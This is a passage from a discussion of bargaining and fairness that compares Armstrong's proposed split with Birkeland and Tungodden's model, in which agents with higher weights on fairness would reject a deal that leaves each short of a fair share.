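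Finally, the agents must be willing to accept less than they consider fair. Armstrong's outcome leaves A and B each 12.5 units short of their fair shares, whereas an ordinary compromise would divide a total shortfall of 12.5 units between them. In Birkeland and Tungodden's model, again treating units as shares, B would prefer no deal to Armstrong's outcome if B's weight on fairness exceeded about 21. People with the average weights that experimenters have estimated, 6.0 and 7.7, would accept it. An agent with a weight of 50 would reject it, although two such agents could still agree on a split between their demands.
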